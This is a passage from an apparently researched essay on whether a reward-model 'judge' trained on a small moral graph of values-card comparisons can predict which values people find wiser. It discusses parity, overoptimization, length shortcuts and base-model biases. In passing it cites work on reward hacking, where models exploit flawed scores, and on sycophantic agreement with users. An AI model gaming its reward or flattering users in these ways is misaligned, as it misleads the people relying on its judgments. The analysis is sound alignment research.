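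This account has shaped the moral graph, since GPT-4's stories are meant to show a person clarifying what really mattered. The narrator of the astronomy story also corrects a mistake, the assumption that success requires forcing oneself. But the story could easily be reversed. A narrator who has followed every new interest and finished nothing could keep to a routine for the first time, complete a project, and realize that enthusiasm was not enough. Taylor expects that when a change is a real gain, no equally plausible story leads back from the better position to the worse one. If both stories are plausible, the trial's story does not show that curiosity is wiser than discipline. Each narrator may only have learned that they were relying too much on one thing.

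Taylor's account also limits what a rated pair can show about an unrated one. He says that an argument about a transition is only comparative. It can show that people who hold one position would do better to move to another, but it need not imply anything for people who hold a third. Even if curiosity is a gain over discipline, that does not settle how curiosity compares with a healthy family environment. One would have to find out what mistake a person corrects by moving between those two values. A judge could correctly guess the answer from votes on other pairs, but those votes would not make it correct.

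In *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that the evidence from transitions is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism, so he doubts that transitions can establish such facts. For example, someone who joins a religion and someone who leaves it may each describe the change as overcoming an error, and be equally sure of it. Levy adds that even if the arguments worked, they would not show that a person who kept to the old practice was irrational. Taylor himself accepts that reason may be unable to settle some disputes, especially between very different cultures. Even if such facts exist, nobody has a list of them that a developer could use to mark the judge's answers.

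### Two values on a par

The standards so far give no reason to expect that every pair has a winner. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good, contrary to what people usually assume. She calls such things "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

A blog post, *Parity of Value* (2007), sets out her argument with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems to be the greater creative genius. A slightly improved Mozart, who wrote one more masterpiece, would be a greater genius than the actual Mozart, but he still would not seem greater than Michelangelo. If Mozart and Michelangelo had been exactly equal, even a small improvement would have put Mozart ahead. So neither is greater, and they are not equal.

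Mozart and Michelangelo might be impossible to compare, so Chang adds another argument. Both are clearly better than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. Suppose Talentlessi improves in many small steps until he is as good as Mozart. It seems implausible that one small step could turn a composer who can be compared with Michelangelo into one who can't. If no step does this, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and the remaining possibility is that they are on a par.

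Parity would be a serious problem for a judge that gives each value a single score. Suppose igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment are on a par, and the judge scores both at 1.0, giving each a 50% chance of being wiser. Someone then adds a useful item to the curiosity card, and its score rises to 1.2. The judge now gives curiosity a 55% chance of being wiser, although the small improvement should not have made it wiser than a healthy family environment. Other scores would not help, because equal scores become unequal as soon as either card improves, and unequal scores already rank one value above the other. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* states more generally that if neither of two items is better and they are not equally good, no assignment of numbers can represent how they compare.

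A developer might give each value a range of scores and pick no winner when two ranges overlap. But Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges can't represent parity. It might be better to let the judge answer "neither" as a separate option.

The main objection to parity, made by Elson (2014) in *Heaps and Chains*, is that the small steps rely on the vagueness of "comparable". In the old puzzle about a heap of sand, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. In the same way, many harmless-looking steps could lead from a composer who can be compared with Michelangelo to one who can't. If Elson is right, the steps do not prove that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. But the judge would still have no winner to predict, because if two values can't be compared, neither is wiser.

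A vote of "neither" does not prove that two values are on a par. Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022), distinguishes parity from incomparability, from cases with no definite answer, and from ignorance. She also says that every comparison is made in some respect, so two values might be on a par as ways of motivating a child but not as ways of raising one. Someone may still find a further value that determines when curiosity should apply and when a healthy family environment should. In that case, the two looked on a par only because people had not yet learned how to balance them.

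### What a prediction of 50% can mean

Suppose the judge gives "Informed Autonomy" a probability of 0.5 against "Faith-Anchored Personal Growth" when someone asks for advice about an abortion. To find out what the 0.5 means, the developer asks 100 people, who can choose either value or answer "neither is wiser". The table shows three invented results, all compatible with the judge's prediction.

| Meaning of 0.5 | Autonomy | Faith | Neither | What to do |
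|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public is split | 48 | 47 | 5 | Decide how to treat the disagreement |
| The values are on a par | 4 | 3 | 93 | Allow either value |
| The judge does not know | 85 | 10 | 5 | Use the new votes to train the judge |

If the public is split, more votes will only confirm the split. The developer has to make a political choice, such as holding an ordinary vote or offering different models to different groups. If the values are on a par, there may be no dispute to settle. Klingefjord and colleagues leave some pairs out of the graph, which lets the model use its discretion. The chatbot could also ask the user which value matters more to her. If the judge had no useful evidence, there was already an answer, and leaving the choice to the chatbot would ignore what 85 people think.

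The result depends on letting people answer "neither". If the 93 people in the second row had to choose one of the two values, they might choose almost at random, and their votes would then look like those of a split public. A prediction of 0.5 can also come from a cycle in the votes, so the developer can't tell what it means from the number alone.

When the public is evenly split, 0.5 is an excellent answer if the judge is supposed to predict votes, but it may be wrong if the judge is supposed to identify the wiser value, because the split may mean only that half the voters are mistaken.

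### What counts as overoptimization

Researchers could detect overoptimization in ordinary reward models because they had already chosen a source for the gold score. Anyone optimizing a system against a wiser-than judge would also have to choose a standard of correctness before "overoptimization" had a definite meaning.

Suppose an AI keeps rewriting a value to raise its score, and the card becomes more and more inspiring. If raters would still vote for each new version over the last, the AI has not overoptimized by the standard of their votes. But people who tried to live by the later versions might find them useless and go back to an earlier one. By the standard of votes after experience, the AI would have gone too far, even though the card's score and its support from ordinary raters were both still rising. On Taylor's account, a new version would be an improvement if it corrected a mistake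 in the one before. If the later versions were on a par with the earlier ones, the rewriting would have made the value neither better nor worse.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values, as they define them, are less prone to overoptimization than goals or preferences because they are closer to what people really care about. Testing this claim requires first deciding how to measure what people really care about. For now, new votes are the only one of these standards that developers can measure at scale. Developers can use them to see when a judge stops predicting what people would call wiser, but a judge that passes this test may still be wrong about which values people would keep after living by them.

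## What the judge may learn in place of wisdom

A judge can predict votes correctly without learning what makes one value wiser than another. If the values people call wiser also tend to have longer cards, for example, the judge can do well in training by detecting length alone. Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut. Shortcuts are a particular risk with a moral graph because a language model shaped every comparison before anyone voted on it.

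### What GPT-4 settled before the vote

In the trial, a language model wrote the cards, picked the pairs, decided which value in each pair was the improvement and wrote a story in which the change made sense. Participants could accept or reject the improvement but not suggest a different one. Likewise, in the design that the Meaning Alignment Institute published beforehand, participants would compare two values only if the institute's software found a good candidate for a more comprehensive one.

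Participants therefore never rated random pairs. Suppose someone were trained to judge houses from photos taken before and after renovation. She would soon notice that the renovated house has fresh paint, and she would get nearly every pair right. Asked which of two unrelated houses was better built, she might still go by the paint. A judge trained on the graph could likewise learn what GPT-4's improvements have in common, then use those features to compare two unrelated values.

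Every edge also points in the direction GPT-4 proposed. If voters rejected a story, the pair got no edge, rather than one pointing the other way. Klingefjord and colleagues do not describe writing stories in both directions for the same pair. If GPT-4 wrote only one, a judge that guessed which value GPT-4 would present as the improvement would get every edge right without learning anything from the participants. The participants' main contribution was to reject some of the proposals, and the finished graph leaves those rejections out.

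Reward models trained on an AI's labels instead of people's have a related problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed scores, they inherit the blind spots of the AI that supplied the labels. The moral graph is a mixed case, since people could veto GPT-4's proposals. How well the veto protected against GPT-4's blind spots depends on how readily people used it.

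They may have used it too little, because the narrator of each story says that the change was for the better, which makes "yes" the easy answer. Suppose 20% of voters approve any story that reads well, while the other 80% think carefully and split 40 to 60 against the change. Then 52% of all voters (20% + 32%) are in favour, and the pair gets an edge even though most of the careful voters rejected it. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how many answers were "yes", so readers of their paper cannot tell how large this effect was.

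The low level of conflict among the rated pairs could mean that Americans largely share a sense of which values are wiser, or that GPT-4 writes persuasive stories. Klingefjord and colleagues rely on GPT-4 to produce plausible changes of value, and they call their method's resulting susceptibility to model bias "an obvious drawback".

The judge reads the context and the two cards, but not the stories that voters read. If GPT-4 wrote moving stories about self-discovery and dull ones about duty, voters would approve more of the changes towards self-discovery. The judge would have to predict those votes from what is on the cards, and could learn to rate self-discovery as wiser than duty.

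### A judge that reads only length

Suppose that in 90 of the 100 rated pairs, the wiser card is also the longer one. A developer trains a judge on 80 of the pairs and tests it on the other 20, with the same proportion in both sets. A judge that always picks the longer card gets 18 of the 20 right, or 90%. But if length and wisdom are unrelated in the pairs nobody rated, that judge will be right on only half of the pairs in which one card is wiser.

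Training strongly rewards the judge for using length. A judge that gives every pair 50% has an average loss of 0.69. One that gives the longer card a 90% chance of winning has a loss of 0.33, so this one feature removes more than half of the loss. To reduce it further, the judge would have to learn what made the shorter card win in the other 10% of pairs, and the training set contains only eight such pairs.

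The test set has the same weakness. A judge that has learned something about wisdom and one that uses only length may both score 90%. They differ most clearly on pairs where the shorter card is wiser, because the length judge gets all of these wrong. A test set of 20 pairs would include only two such pairs.

More votes of the same kind would not solve the problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain any number of comparisons equally well, so the data may not distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one. If GPT-4 always wrote longer cards for the values it presented as improvements, length would be as confounded with improvement in a thousand edges as in a hundred.

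In the pair of cards from the parenting scenario, a judge that read the whole cards could pick the wiser one by its length. "Igniting Curiosity", the wiser card, has 44 words including its title, and "Inspiring Discipline" has 33. The difference comes from the summaries, which have 18 and 6 words respectively. The lists are almost equally long, at 24 and 25 words, so a judge that read only the lists would have no useful length difference here. One pair doesn't show whether the other 99 follow the same pattern, but the institute put the graph online, so a developer could count the words in the rest.

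If the count showed a pattern, she could not treat all of it as error. A card for honesty that also covers when to be tactful needs more words than a card for plain honesty. So some of the connection between length and wisdom may be real, and a judge that ignored length completely could lose useful information.

### Shortcuts in judges of chatbot answers

Length was among the first shortcuts researchers found in reward models. Singhal and colleagues (2024) reported that longer answers tended to be labeled as preferred in the training comparisons. Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user's opinions instead of giving a neutral answer. Reward models might learn to score such answers higher if raters like being agreed with.

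These early findings left open whether the models preferred length itself or something that came with it, since a long answer may also be more complete. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this by changing one feature at a time. For each of five features, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each to add more of the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites, and ideally differed only in that feature. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

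The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models, all trained on one large collection of comparisons, and to three chatbots acting as judges. The right-hand column below is a guess at how each feature might appear on a values card.

| Feature added | How the models judged the answers | Possible form on a values card |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Preferred the wordier answer 60.1% of the time | A longer summary or more items |
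| List format | Preferred the list 89.5% of the time, and reward models mostly agreed with people | Little room, since every card has a list |
| Jargon | Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs | The vocabulary of therapy or self-help |
| Vagueness | Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs | Items that would fit almost any situation |
| Agreement with the user | Chatbots preferred it 75–85% of the time, people about half | A card that affirms whatever the user believes |

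On jargon and vagueness, the reward models agreed with people less often than a coin toss would. But a strong preference for a feature is not a mistake if people share it, and people largely shared the models' preference for lists.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Across the features, the correlation with the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs was +0.36, and with people's choices it was −0.12. So the models on average favoured features that people slightly disliked, and a weak pattern in the training data may have been enough to cause this.

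The worry is that a wiser-than judge's data could contain much stronger patterns than chatbot comparisons, which come from many sources and cover many subjects. The trial's cards all came from one language model working from one set of prompts, so any pattern in how it wrote improved values could appear throughout the graph. The list format that the models favoured most strongly would do little harm, though, because all the cards share it.

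Retraining the reward models on examples where the answer with the added feature was labelled worse reduced their disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. But a developer can write such examples only if she knows which shortcut she is looking for.

Correcting one shortcut can also lead to another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a reward model and subtracted either 0.04 or 0.08 points for every word or part of a word in its answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change during training. They repeated each setting four times with different random starting points, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain the result.

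This experiment concerns a chatbot under training pressure. A judge that only compares cards might behave differently, but the explanation could still apply. Length and confident tone are both partly related to quality and to each other, so when training stops rewarding one, relying on the other becomes more useful. If a developer evened out the length of the cards, her judge might start favoring warmth instead. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove a bias from preference learning and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature.

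### Values already in the base model

A wiser-than judge would start as a language model whose training text may already favour some values over others. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that ordinary reward models keep such leanings. They tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma models, by asking questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recording the score each reward model gave to every word in its vocabulary.

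The models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about agency, or individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma did so for words about communion, or relationships with others, such as "love" and "friends". One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. On the question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama version variations of "Freedom".

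To see how long the difference lasts, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. More data helped, and with around 100,000 comparisons the gap between Llama and Gemma had mostly gone. But a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two with that much data. Using a larger model may not help, because when the researchers compared the underlying language models directly, the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" generally increased with size.

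Even the smallest training set in these experiments left a clear gap, though its roughly 13,000 comparisons were several times the number of votes in the moral graph trial. If the same held for values cards, two developers could train judges on the same 100 edges and get different answers to unrated comparisons because one started from Llama and the other from Gemma. The judges would be likely to disagree when comparing "Informed Autonomy" with "Faith-Anchored Personal Growth". The Llama models' preference for freedom might favour the first, while the Gemma models' higher scores for words about sanctity might favour the second.

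This analogy may be too pessimistic. Most of the 100,000 comparisons were about ordinary chatbot answers, and few had much to do with freedom or love. A vote on two values compares them directly, so it might change the model's leanings more than an ordinary comparison does. One-word answers are also very different from full cards, although Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer answers showed similar patterns. Nobody has run the experiment on a moral graph.

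Klingefjord and colleagues considered leaving a model's values implicit and asking it to judge its own answers by a word like "wise". They rejected this because nobody could know what the model's values were, or ensure that it had the best ones instead of average ones or ones "unfairly biased by its training set". The same objection applies to a judge trained on 100 edges, because it would decide most comparisons from what it had learned before that training.

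### Whether specific cards leave less room for shortcuts

Supporters of moral graphs could reply that values cards are unusually hard to judge by their tone. Klingefjord and colleagues compare them with statements that people submitted and voted for in an earlier public process for choosing an AI's rules, such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Almost anyone can approve of these, because each reader can decide what they mean. According to the paper, the items on a values card are "never nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid".

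Some of the cards support this claim. One of the paper's examples, "Epistemic Humility", has an item about attending to doubts about a claim that come from the limits of the methods behind it. A judge could use this item to distinguish the card from other kinds of honesty. The trial's "Religious Adherence" card is much less specific. One of its items is "actions that align with the user's religious beliefs", which could mean attending a service, refusing a medical treatment or forgiving a brother.

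Some of this breadth is deliberate. The institute's 2023 proposal says that the language model's wording makes it easier for people with different ideologies to embrace the same card. Klingefjord and colleagues add that they can adjust how specific the cards are to help the cards apply in new situations. Both aims are reasonable, but each pushes the model that writes the cards away from wording that would put someone off. The paper takes participants' readiness to choose cards from other scenarios as evidence that the cards apply widely, but participants would also choose them readily if many were broad enough to suit anything.

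Reward models often preferred vague answers where people did not, which is a bad sign if the cards differ in how vague they are. Those questions were mostly about research on language technology, where vagueness is clearly a fault. Vagueness is harder to judge in values, because the institute treats a wiser value as a more comprehensive one, and a card that really covers more may look much like one that only sounds broad.

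Even if every card were perfectly specific, a judge could still learn other shortcuts, such as preferring detail, because specific cards tend to be longer. A hypothetical card called "Winning the Argument" could list things to look for, including moments when the other person hesitates, words they have used loosely, and admissions they made earlier. It would be as precise as any card from the trial, but few people would call it wise when comforting a friend. The reply is right that a list gives the judge a better basis than tone. Whether the judge uses it depends on the training data, and tone or length might work just as well for the pairs in the graph.

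### Whose judgments the judge would learn

A judge free of all these shortcuts would still learn the judgments of particular people. The participants were all Americans, and Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen how well their process works in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The votes also covered only three scenarios, so they would have taught a judge nothing about, say, caring for an elderly parent. For that, the judge would have to rely on its base model or on what people thought about homework and abortion.

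The voters on each edge may not have been representative, even if the whole sample was. Participants saw stories close to their own value, so people with religious concerns would mostly have voted on religious values. An edge between two religious values may therefore reflect what religious participants thought, but the judge would learn it as the view of Americans in general.

Developers can try to correct for an unrepresentative group of raters. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested two ways of doing this with 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers. The first was sortition, drawing a panel by lot, which governments use to form citizens' assemblies. The researchers drew 145 raters under quotas that matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion, and trained a chatbot only on those raters'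 comparisons. For the second, they used everyone's comparisons but gave more weight to raters whom the lottery was more likely to pick.

They then compared the resulting chatbots with one trained on all the raters equally. The standard was a set of 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write in an earlier study. The chatbot trained on the panel gave the better answer 61.8% of the time, although it learned from only a tenth as many comparisons. The one trained with weights did so 52.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Choosing raters carefully can apparently matter more than having many of them, while reweighting them achieved very little.

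However, GPT-5.2 wrote the test questions and decided which answers were better, so the results may partly reflect that model's own idea of the principles. Also, only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The others, 27 of them from the UK, fit the quotas for age, education or religion but lived elsewhere. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values". For example, a British Catholic and an American Catholic may have very different views on abortion.

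Reweighting also can't add opinions nobody gave. Suppose a faith makes up 4% of the population but only 10 of the 500 participants, or 2%. A developer could count their votes twice, but those votes, at most 30 in total, would still come from the same ten people. If one of them had unusual views, those would count twice as well. If the sample had no members of that faith, the developer would have no votes from them to reweight.

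Choosing new raters at random could bring in the missing people, and a developer who could afford it might choose them from every country. This would help the judge better reflect what people think about the stories they read. But if she kept the rest of the procedure, a language model would still choose the pairs, and GPT-4 would still tell each new rater which value the narrator had outgrown.

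## How well learned judges do on unfamiliar comparisons

No published study tests a wiser-than judge on unrated pairs. The closest evidence comes from one step of the moral graph trial, from a model that judges how values apply to situations, and from tests of reward models and chatbots on new questions. A judge usually becomes less accurate when someone tries to push up the scores it gives, and nobody was doing that in any of these cases.

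An unrated comparison can involve two values that people have rated but never against each other, a new value, a new context, or a value that an AI wrote and no rater has lived by. There is some evidence about new contexts, less about the first two cases, and none about values written by an AI.

### Cards from other scenarios

Participants in the trial chose which of six cards would be wise to apply in their own scenario. They picked cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the times they saw them, and cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the times they saw those. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalize, because otherwise they would have expected participants to choose only cards from their own scenario.

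The result shows that people can see a use for a familiar value outside the scenario its card came from, but not that a model can predict wiser-than votes. No model made predictions in this test, and participants did not have to rank the cards. A parent who chose both "Igniting Curiosity" and "Inspiring Discipline" would have said that both apply, not which is wiser.

How the software selected the six cards may also have narrowed the gap between the two percentages. It started with the 12 cards that participants had chosen most often when they saw them, plus the 12 newest, then showed the six most similar to the participant's own value. A parent who had written about listening without judgment might see a similar card from the abortion scenario, but probably not one about turning to the Bible. Showing cards at random would have been a fairer test. Even after this selection, participants passed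 over more than 60% of the cards they saw.

### How values apply to new situations

A model can learn part of this task. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected 31,000 short, human-written descriptions of situations. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that mattered in each situation and marked whether each supported or opposed the action. The researchers trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on these lists and kept a tenth of the situations for testing. For "Gambling with my boss", Kaleido's answers included professionalism as a value opposing the action and personal enjoyment as one supporting it.

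Crowdworkers checked 700 values, rights and duties from the test situations. They agreed with the largest version of Kaleido about the direction 92.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with GPT-4 (93.1%). Kaleido did much worse at judging relevance. Eighteen people said whether each item was relevant, and the correlation between the share who said yes and Kaleido's score ranged from 0.25 for the largest version to 0.31 for the best one. Even at 0.31, the score accounts for only about 10% of the variation in that share.

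The training data may explain this. Kaleido learned relevance by distinguishing the values GPT-4 had listed for a situation from those it had listed for other situations. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this is closer to predicting what GPT-4 would list than to predicting what people would find relevant. A judge trained on the moral graph would have a similar problem, because GPT-4 proposed the direction of every edge.

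Judging which value is wiser is probably more like judging a value's relevance than its direction. Honesty clearly counts against a lie, but people may disagree about how much it matters when the lie protects a friend's feelings.

These results also mainly concern familiar values in new contexts. The data contain 97,700 entries for values but only 4,200 different values, so each appears about 23 times on average. Most of the values in the test situations had probably appeared in Kaleido's training data. In Sorensen and colleagues' example of how its scores respond to context, health is not usually relevant to "Leticia kisses Marco", but it becomes relevant and counts against the kiss if Marco is sick. A wiser-than judge would have to respond to context in a similar way when comparing curiosity and discipline for a child who needs insulin.

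Without further training, Kaleido also answered questions from ETHICS, a benchmark based on several moral theories. It got 76.5% of the utilitarian questions right, compared with 59.4% for ChatGPT after seeing a few examples and 50% for guessing. On questions about commonsense morality, it did worse than ChatGPT (71.5% against 80.3%). What a model learns about values can therefore help with other moral tasks, but not equally with all of them.

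Kaleido's values are mostly single words or short phrases, while a values card lists what to attend to. Some evidence suggests that a longer text can capture much of what guides a person's judgments. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) inferred written descriptions of people's values from examples of their judgments. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the predictive information in those examples. However, they described the people making the judgments, whereas a values card describes what people are asked to judge.

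### New questions with a right answer

Benchmarks for reward models usually test new contexts (the questions) and new items (the answers) together. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 questions, about 70% of them real user questions that earlier benchmarks had not used. For most questions, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The best model averaged 84.1%, where guessing would get 25%.

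Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which reused existing questions and offered only two answers. Unfamiliar questions may not explain the whole drop, because a judge that prefers the right answer to any single wrong one 95% of the time would pick it from four answers only 86% of the time, if its errors were independent.

The researchers could check most of these answers. For example, a program can check whether an answer avoids the letter "u". Malik and colleagues chose to test accuracy rather than preference partly because preferences are subjective. A judge can therefore do well on this benchmark by spotting mistakes, but a less wise value usually contains no such mistake.

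One part of the benchmark is closer to comparing two values when neither is wiser. It has 102 questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to which red and green are equally good answers. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the differences among the right ones. The model with the best overall result scored 81.2% on this part. So a judge with a single scale can learn to give equally good answers similar scores, at least when they are obviously equally good. It is much less obvious that neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment is wiser than the other.

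### New questions of taste

Reward models do worse when there is no mistake to find. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compares seven reward models whose scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. On subjective questions about daily life, all seven scored between 60.0% and 68.7%, so being much better at recognizing correct answers gave a model little advantage.

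One reason may be that people disagree. The paper concludes that people split roughly 70 to 30 on subjective questions. If so, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen person only about 70% of the time. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) supports this explanation. Reward models levelled off at 70–75% when predicting which answer suited a particular person, but a judge given that person's own criteria reached about 98–99%.

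A wiser-than judge would have no information about who was voting either. This would hardly matter if people agree about the unrated pairs as much as they did about the rated ones. Where people disagree about a pair, even a perfect judge could not match everyone's vote.

Disagreement cannot explain every failure, though. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed texts with obvious errors and avoided large differences in length. They kept a pair only if at least two of three trained raters preferred the same text and its score was at least one point higher on a four-point scale. Four standard reward models still picked the preferred text only 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Two of the four have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving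 out one of the two sets raises the average only to 53.5%.

A similar comparison on the moral graph would involve two sensible, well-written values, one of which most people find wiser. If the results from creative writing carry over, an ordinary reward model might be almost useless at picking the wiser one without training on votes about values.

The same study tested three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. The best was right on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones, while the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. But in *LitBench* (2025), another study of creative writing, reasoning made reward models less accurate. So a developer can't assume that reasoning about the two cards first would make a wiser-than judge more accurate.

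Training on the right kind of votes looks more promising. The reward models in *LitBench* learned from readers' votes on Reddit, and they outperformed chatbots that had no such training. They also did better than chance on new stories written for new prompts, although people disagreed with the judge's choice 40% of the time. This is some of the closest evidence on how a judge would handle new values, since it had to assess unfamiliar stories by what readers had liked in others. But stories differ from values, and Reddit offers far more votes than the moral graph trial did.

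The same answer can also be right in one context and wrong in another. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 cases in which the prompts express different preferences. The best model chose the fitting answer from several candidates only 49.27% of the time. A wiser-than judge with the same weakness might keep favouring curiosity regardless of the details given about the child.

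### Whether larger judges do better

Language models generally improve with size and training data, so a developer might expect a larger judge to do better on unfamiliar values. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this for preferences in *WorldPM* (2025). They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers. They then tested the models on comparisons from other sources.

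With more data, models of every size got better at detecting deceptive flaws, such as a fluent answer that does not address the question. On questions with known answers, in fields such as maths and coding, the largest model improved steadily while the smallest did not improve on any test. On subjective comparisons, more data did not help at any size, and the model with 72 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion.

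Wang and colleagues think this is partly because of how people and chatbots rated the test answers. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, but many ratings still favoured long, elaborate answers. When they adjusted for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on most subjective tests. More training data still did not help, which they call an open question. A larger wiser-than judge might therefore be somewhat better, but there is little reason to expect the steady gains seen on questions with known answers.

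The same training runs show that a judge can partly learn to rely less on a shortcut, in this case favoring longer answers. Early on, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which readers had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. As it saw more data, its accuracy on the second group rose slowly without falling on the first. This took millions of pairs, whereas the moral graph has only 100 edges.

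The subject of the votes made little difference. A model trained on votes from across StackExchange correctly predicted people's preferences between chatbot answers 62.8% of the time, compared with 62.9% for one trained only on its maths board. This is mildly encouraging for new contexts, because a judge trained on votes about homework and abortion might also learn something that applies to caring for an elderly parent. But a judge trained on votes about maths answers may mostly learn to recognize clear and careful writing, which would not help it choose between two clearly written cards.

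A developer with few votes about values could start from a model that has already learned from forum votes. Wang and colleagues trained such models on about 7,000 further comparisons from another source. For the largest model, learning from forum votes first raised accuracy on one set of maths questions from 69.9% to 77.2%, but on people's preferences between chatbot answers only from 64.8% to 66.7%. A judge of wisdom would probably gain closer to the smaller amount.

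### Rewording and reordering

A judge should give the same answer if someone swaps the two cards or rewords them without changing their meaning. Swapping the cards makes no difference to a judge that scores each one separately, but it can affect a judge that reads both together. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that language models acting as judges often favour an answer because of its position, especially when the two answers are close in quality. It also describes maths problems in which models' answers leaned towards whichever word, such as "more" or "less", the question used. A judge might likewise give conflicting answers to "Which value is wiser?" and "Which value is less wise?"

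Similar problems affect language models' moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about these judgments could not be upheld. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) likewise warns that an apparent difference in values is "uninterpretable if an equivalent format would reverse it".

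Rewording seems to be a smaller problem, as long as the point of view stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 129,156 judgments by four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1. Surface changes to the description of a moral conflict changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range for asking the models the same question again (4–13%). But retelling the events from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, and ambiguous cases were the least stable.

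The short contexts in a moral graph can also reflect a point of view. "When motivation is an issue" focuses on what the child lacks, while "When a child ignores instructions" would describe the same scenario from the parent's side. A judge might favour curiosity with the first wording and discipline with the second.

Newer models also handle simple rewording well. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical cases, rewording only the phrases that expressed a value. On average, fewer than 9% of decisions changed, not reliably more than the 3% that changed when the researchers repeated the original wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 choices, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Rewording the choices had no reliable effect on any of the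 models.

Stable ratings are a fault, however, when the meaning changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When "things for themselves" became "food for their children", the rating fell to −0.32. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed, going from 3.70 to 3.81. It is an old, small model, and newer ones may do better. But a wiser-than judge would make the same kind of mistake if it recommended curiosity for the child who needs insulin because people had found curiosity wiser for homework.

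A judge can also become more consistent without becoming better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model by having it reward its own moral arguments. Swapping the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous scenarios before training and 6.6% afterwards. But when the researchers presented a conflict from each side in turn, the model sided with the narrator about as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%).

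Showing the original model four carefully chosen examples, with no further training, improved both results, to 2.1% and 26.8%. Four random examples also made the model more consistent (4.3% of verdicts changed), but it sided with the narrator slightly more often (48.8%). Almost any examples seem to make a model more consistent, so consistency is weak evidence that its judgments are sound.

Consistency is most useful for comparing two values that people have rated only against others, because the judge's answer has to fit the votes on those other pairs. Reward-model benchmarks do not test this, since the answers they compare are new. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) comes closer. The researchers wanted to test whether models' choices were transitive, so they showed the models pairs of situations involving different moral principles, in both orders, and asked which was morally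 worse. Even if a wiser-than judge passed such a test, its answers might differ from how people would vote.

### Learning from a weaker judge

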